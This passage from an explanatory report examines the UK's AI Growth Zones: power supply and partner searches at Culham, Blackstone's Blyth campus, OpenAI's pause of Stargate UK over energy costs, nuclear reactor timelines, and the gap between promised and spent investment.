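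Doug Parr, policy director of Greenpeace UK, doubted that small modular reactors would cut costs. He said solar panels became cheap because factories produced them in vast numbers, and three Rolls-Royce reactors at Wylfa are far from mass production. The few small reactors built in other countries had run into the same cost problems as large ones. Parr also argued that lithium-ion batteries, whose price had more than halved since 2018, weaken the case for nuclear power as a backup for wind and solar.

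Dumitriu replied to the point about cost overruns that Britain also pays too much for railways and trams, and nobody treats that as an argument against having them. He said subsidies had made wind and solar cheaper by paying for early projects, and he wanted nuclear power to have the same chance. But in The Spectator he admitted that nuclear power has tended to get more expensive as the world has built more of it, which he blamed on ever-stricter regulation.

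Some evidence suggests that repeating a reactor design saves time and money. Fiona Rayment, president of the Nuclear Institute, told the committee that builders had cut the schedule for Hinkley's second reactor by about 30 per cent compared with the first. Sizewell C's developers, who are copying Hinkley's design, expect to save around 20 per cent. That would not bring costs down even to French levels, though. On Dumitriu's Spectator figures, a plant 20 per cent cheaper than Hinkley would still cost 44 per cent more than Flamanville 3.

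### Whether reactors could arrive by 2030

New reactors will almost certainly come too late for the zones' first data centres. Thomas told MPs in December 2025 that Hinkley, which is already under construction, would take another seven years to finish if there were no more delays. Rayment expected the most mature advanced modular reactors, which use newer types of cooling and fuel, by around the mid-2030s or perhaps 2040. The companies behind those proposed for Hartlepool hope to have some working by 2035.

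Faster regulation would not change this much. South Korean companies built reactors in the United Arab Emirates in seven years each, which Rayment cited as an example of what a mature industry can do. If a developer began building at that speed in January 2028, just after the government's deadline for the Fingleton reforms, its reactor would be ready in 2035. The reactors planned for Wylfa would together produce 1.5GW, enough for three 500MW campuses, but they would also have to supply other customers.

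Forecasts for other countries are similar. In the International Energy Agency's main scenario, renewables meet nearly half of the growth in data centres' electricity use between 2024 and 2030, and new nuclear plants meet almost none. Green (2026), a critic of nuclear power, cites this scenario in *Will data centres go nuclear?* and warns that technology companies' plans to finance small reactors do not amount to secure funding. Dumitriu hopes these companies will pay for British reactors, but the same caution applies until they sign contracts.

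Offshore wind farms take three or four years to build, according to Thomas, so some that start soon could be ready by around 2030, but they would not supply a data centre on a still day. In its first years, a campus at Blyth or Culham would have to rely on the existing grid for much of its power, with gas plants making up for the lack of wind.

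## What happened at Culham and in the North East, and how did Dumitriu respond?

Culham became an AI Growth Zone in January 2025 and the North East in September 2025, but in late 2026 both are still mostly plans. It is unclear whether Dumitriu has commented publicly on either site. His main arguments about data centres concern national policy, especially the price of power and who pays for the grid. The two sites are relevant to those arguments because they ran into different problems. Culham has land and electricity but still seems to lack a developer, while the North East had developers and a famous customer, but the customer paused its project over costs.

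### Why ministers chose Culham

Culham has an unusually large electricity supply because of the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor that the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) operated there from 1983 to 2023. JET ran in short pulses that used a huge amount of power. In a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, UKAEA put the supply left over after JET's closure at 575MW at peak but only 144MW in steady use. A data centre runs day and night, so it needs steady power, which explains why ministers planned only 100MW at first. Reaching 500MW would take more than three times the 144MW available for steady use.

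In its *Invitation to Express Interest*, published in August 2025, UKAEA offered investors a first plot of at least 10 acres with about 100MW of power. It expected up to 20MW of that, or equivalent services, to be available on demand for fusion and other research. Other applicants for zone status had to show 100 acres and 500MW, so Culham's initial offer was a tenth of the land and a fifth of the power. UKAEA said it was exploring a larger plot and a data centre of up to 500MW.

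### The search for a partner

Ministers made Culham's designation subject to a deal with a private partner. Tim Bestwick, UKAEA's chief technology officer, said in a February interview with UKTN, *‘Exciting plans’ ahead for Culham, Britain’s first AI growth zone* (2025), that the search for a partner had already begun. Addison (2025) reported in *Data centre developer SUB1 enlisted*, for the property news service CoStar, that UKAEA had appointed SUB1 in June. SUB1's job was to advise on the project, not to build it. The formal call for investors came on 12 August, with a deadline of 15 September, and UKAEA planned to invite companies to the next stage in October.

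UKAEA wanted a partner to do much more than build one data centre. According to its *Strategic Investment Opportunity at Culham Campus*, the partner would first write a commercial masterplan for the campus. It would then raise the money to develop or refurbish the site plot by plot, starting with the AI data centre. This may have reduced the number of bidders. A data centre company may not want to redevelop a science campus, and a property investor would need to find a company to use the computers.

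UKAEA does not appear to have named a partner since. On 30 November 2026, Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* still listed Culham as one of three proposed data centres in the county, with the others at Bicester and Kidlington.

The power supply also needs work. In its procurement notice, UKAEA promised a second, backup connection to the National Grid by mid-2026. In its *UK Atomic Energy Authority strategy 2026 to 2030* (2026), updated that April, it planned to buy new high-capacity cables in 2026 and switch on a new high-voltage substation in 2027, but did not expect the new grid infrastructure to be fully operational until 2028. These may be separate upgrades, but a developer that signed up today would probably have to plan around them.

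South Oxfordshire, the district that includes Culham, is approving few data centre plans of any kind. It granted eight relevant planning permissions in 2023, five in 2024 and one in 2025. The property data firm Search Acumen counted them using freedom of information requests, and Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reported the results in August 2026.

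This is weak evidence that zone status has failed, since the numbers are tiny and cover the whole district. A large scheme can also take more than a year to prepare. Andrew Lloyd, Search Acumen's managing director, suggested that developers might be waiting for confirmed grid connections and more certain demand before paying planning fees. At Culham, the simpler explanation is that nobody can apply for the main data centre until there is a partner, so a quicker council decision would make no difference.

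### Sunrise, the supercomputer at Culham

The most concrete progress at Culham is on Sunrise, a publicly funded supercomputer that UKAEA will use for fusion research. Ministers announced it in March 2026 in *£45M for UK's first AI supercomputer to accelerate fusion energy* and called it a "key first step" in establishing the zone. It needs 1.4MW, 1.4 per cent of the power planned for the first data centre.

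Sunrise's opening date has slipped at least twice. Ministers first aimed for June 2026. UKAEA's April strategy gave a deadline of September, and its *£45 million ‘Sunrise’ AI supercomputer to power new AI Growth Zone* (2026) moved the start to October. In mid-September, UKAEA announced in *UK and US fusion supercomputers to be linked across Atlantic* (2026) that it planned to connect Sunrise to an American fusion research system. It is not clear whether Sunrise is running yet.

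The April strategy also sets a September 2026 target to "deliver the Government's first AI Growth Zone" by "beginning operations of Sunrise". On that wording, UKAEA could declare the zone delivered without a commercial data centre. The strategy allocates £125 million of public money to the zone up to 2030, all for fusion research. Of this, £45 million is for Sunrise and £80 million is for research computing and for preparing to use a larger supercomputer later. The data centre that ministers promised in January 2025 still depends on private investors.

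### The North East and the campus at Blyth

The North East was the first zone ministers named after they opened applications, so its backers presumably had to show they could get 500MW. The UK government designated it on 17 September 2025, with a target of 1.1GW within six years, and presented Blackstone, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia as partners.

Blackstone's £10 billion campus at Blyth is the largest firm commitment. Clark and colleagues say it could hold up to ten data centres, and they expect 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested. Construction would temporarily employ more people. In late November 2026, Clark and colleagues still described the campus as a future project.

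Planning permission seems to have been easier to get in the North East than in Oxfordshire. North Tyneside, the district that includes the zone's other site at Cobalt Park, granted ten relevant permissions in 2025, up from four the year before. Data Centre Review pointed out that many of the approved projects were already in the planning system when ministers designated the zone in September 2025. So zone status can't explain much of the increase.

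### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

Cobalt Park was also supposed to house part of Stargate UK, OpenAI's plan to run its models on computers in Britain. Under the plan described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK*, Nscale, a British data centre company, would provide the capacity at several sites and Nvidia would provide the chips. OpenAI expected to sell the service to customers who wanted their data processed in the country, such as public services, banks and national security bodies.

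OpenAI's commitment was weaker than the publicity suggested. It would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would consider renting them, and the number might later rise to 31,000. The project was based on a memorandum of understanding with the government, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Companies can usually withdraw from such agreements without penalty.

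On 9 April 2026, just after that first quarter ended, OpenAI paused the project. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The regulation was mainly copyright law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have restarted or cancelled the project since.

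The energy explanation is plausible but incomplete. British electricity was already among the most expensive in Europe when OpenAI announced Stargate UK, although Computer Weekly reported that the company was worried about rising costs. The copyright explanation is weaker, because the dispute is largely about what companies may use to train their models, whereas OpenAI described Stargate UK as a way to run models it already had. OpenAI also had its own reasons to save money. Bloomberg reported that it was cutting back ambitious spending plans before a stock market listing.

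The government's electricity discount was evidently not enough to keep the project going. The discount will not start until April 2027, and it would have been worth little to OpenAI. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 31,000 chips would draw roughly 60MW. At £14 per megawatt-hour, the discount would save about £7 million a year, while the chips would cost more than £1 billion.

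On the same assumption, even the full Stargate UK would have used only about 5 per cent of the 1.1GW planned for the North East. The zone lost its best-known customer when the project was paused, but this left almost all of that capacity for others, if they will pay British prices. Dumitriu estimated in October 2026 that electricity makes up about a fifth of a data centre's costs in Britain. That supports OpenAI's complaint about energy, though most of the cost is for other things.

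Nscale has since lost another big customer, this time outside the zones. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to rent computing capacity at a data centre Nscale planned in Loughton, north-east of London. It pulled out in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) had reported a long wait for power at what appears to be the same project. Zone status is meant to prevent such waits, so Loughton is some evidence that a site that already has power is worth having.

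New nuclear power will not solve the North East's price problem soon. Even if the reactors proposed at Hartlepool, further down the coast, start on time in 2035, that will be about four years after the zone is supposed to reach 1.1GW.

### The later zones

North Wales has a nuclear project nearby, but the timing is no better. UK ministers announced the zone in *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs* on the same day as they announced small modular reactors at Wylfa. The zone has one site on Anglesey and another at Trawsfynydd, on the mainland. Ministers initially approved three reactors, subject to contract, and thought Wylfa might have room for eight. They want the reactors to supply the grid from the mid-2030s, so a data centre that opened sooner would need other power until then.

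The consortium leading the zone includes the ferry company Stena Line, Anglesey's council and Bangor University. In November 2025 it was still looking for an investment partner, and ministers expected a deal "in the coming months". The forecast of 3,450 jobs includes temporary construction work. Dumitriu has written about Anglesey in The Spectator, but he discussed what the island lost when the old Wylfa station closed, not the data centres.

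Unlike Culham, South Wales has a named company that plans to put computers there. Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, has agreed to install equipment at Vantage Data Centers' campus in Newport. Data Centre Review called this the first announced commercial commitment to use capacity in the zone.

Lanarkshire's backers also promised a new source of power. The UK government's January 2026 progress report on the Action Plan cited a planned micro-grid there as an example of putting zones close to renewable energy. A micro-grid is a local network that links generators directly to their customers. It could reduce what the data centres take from the public grid, but only once it has enough wind, solar or battery capacity. The data centres would probably still need the public grid on windless winter nights.

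In August, ministers announced a further £300 million investment in the Lanarkshire zone and a Scottish base for the computer maker Dell in the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). They said the zone would support more than 3,400 jobs. The original announcement for Lanarkshire was worth £8.2 billion.

### What companies have promised and what they have built

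In its January progress report, the UK government described the zones' first year as a success, crediting them with "generating £28.2 billion in investment" and creating more than 15,000 jobs. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote in the foreword that the government had "moved decisively from ambition to delivery". The introduction more accurately listed delivery of the zones among the tasks still to be done. Companies had promised the £28.2 billion, but ministers did not say how much of it those companies had spent.

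| Zone | Private investment announced | Planned capacity | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culham | No figure | 100MW, possibly 500MW | Search for a partner; public supercomputer of 1.4MW |
| North East | £10 billion from Blackstone, up to £30 billion in all | 1.1GW | OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 |
| North Wales | No figure | At least 500MW under the zone rules | Search for a partner in November 2025 |
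| South Wales | £10 billion | More than 1GW | Nebius agreed to use capacity in Newport |
| Lanarkshire | £8.2 billion | Up to 500MW | £300 million investment and Dell base in August 2026 |

Since three other zones account for the entire £28.2 billion, Culham seems to have contributed nothing to the total a year after its designation.

The total also looks small for the capacity ministers want. In November 2025 they estimated that their reforms could bring in 4GW of extra capacity worth £109 billion, or about £27 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, £28.2 billion would pay for roughly 1GW, while five zones of 500MW each would cost about £68 billion. The £28.2 billion and £109 billion figures may not cover the same things, because a developer often pays for the building and leaves its tenants to buy the chips. If the £28.2 billion excludes chips, the zones need tenants to spend tens of billions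 more, and OpenAI's pause matters for more than the 60MW or so it might have used.

Ministers planned to designate a "small number" of further zones after January 2026, but had not done so by late November. Some large computing projects have opened in Britain since the Action Plan came out, but not in the zones. The government switched on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, in Bristol in July 2025, and Google has opened a data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire.
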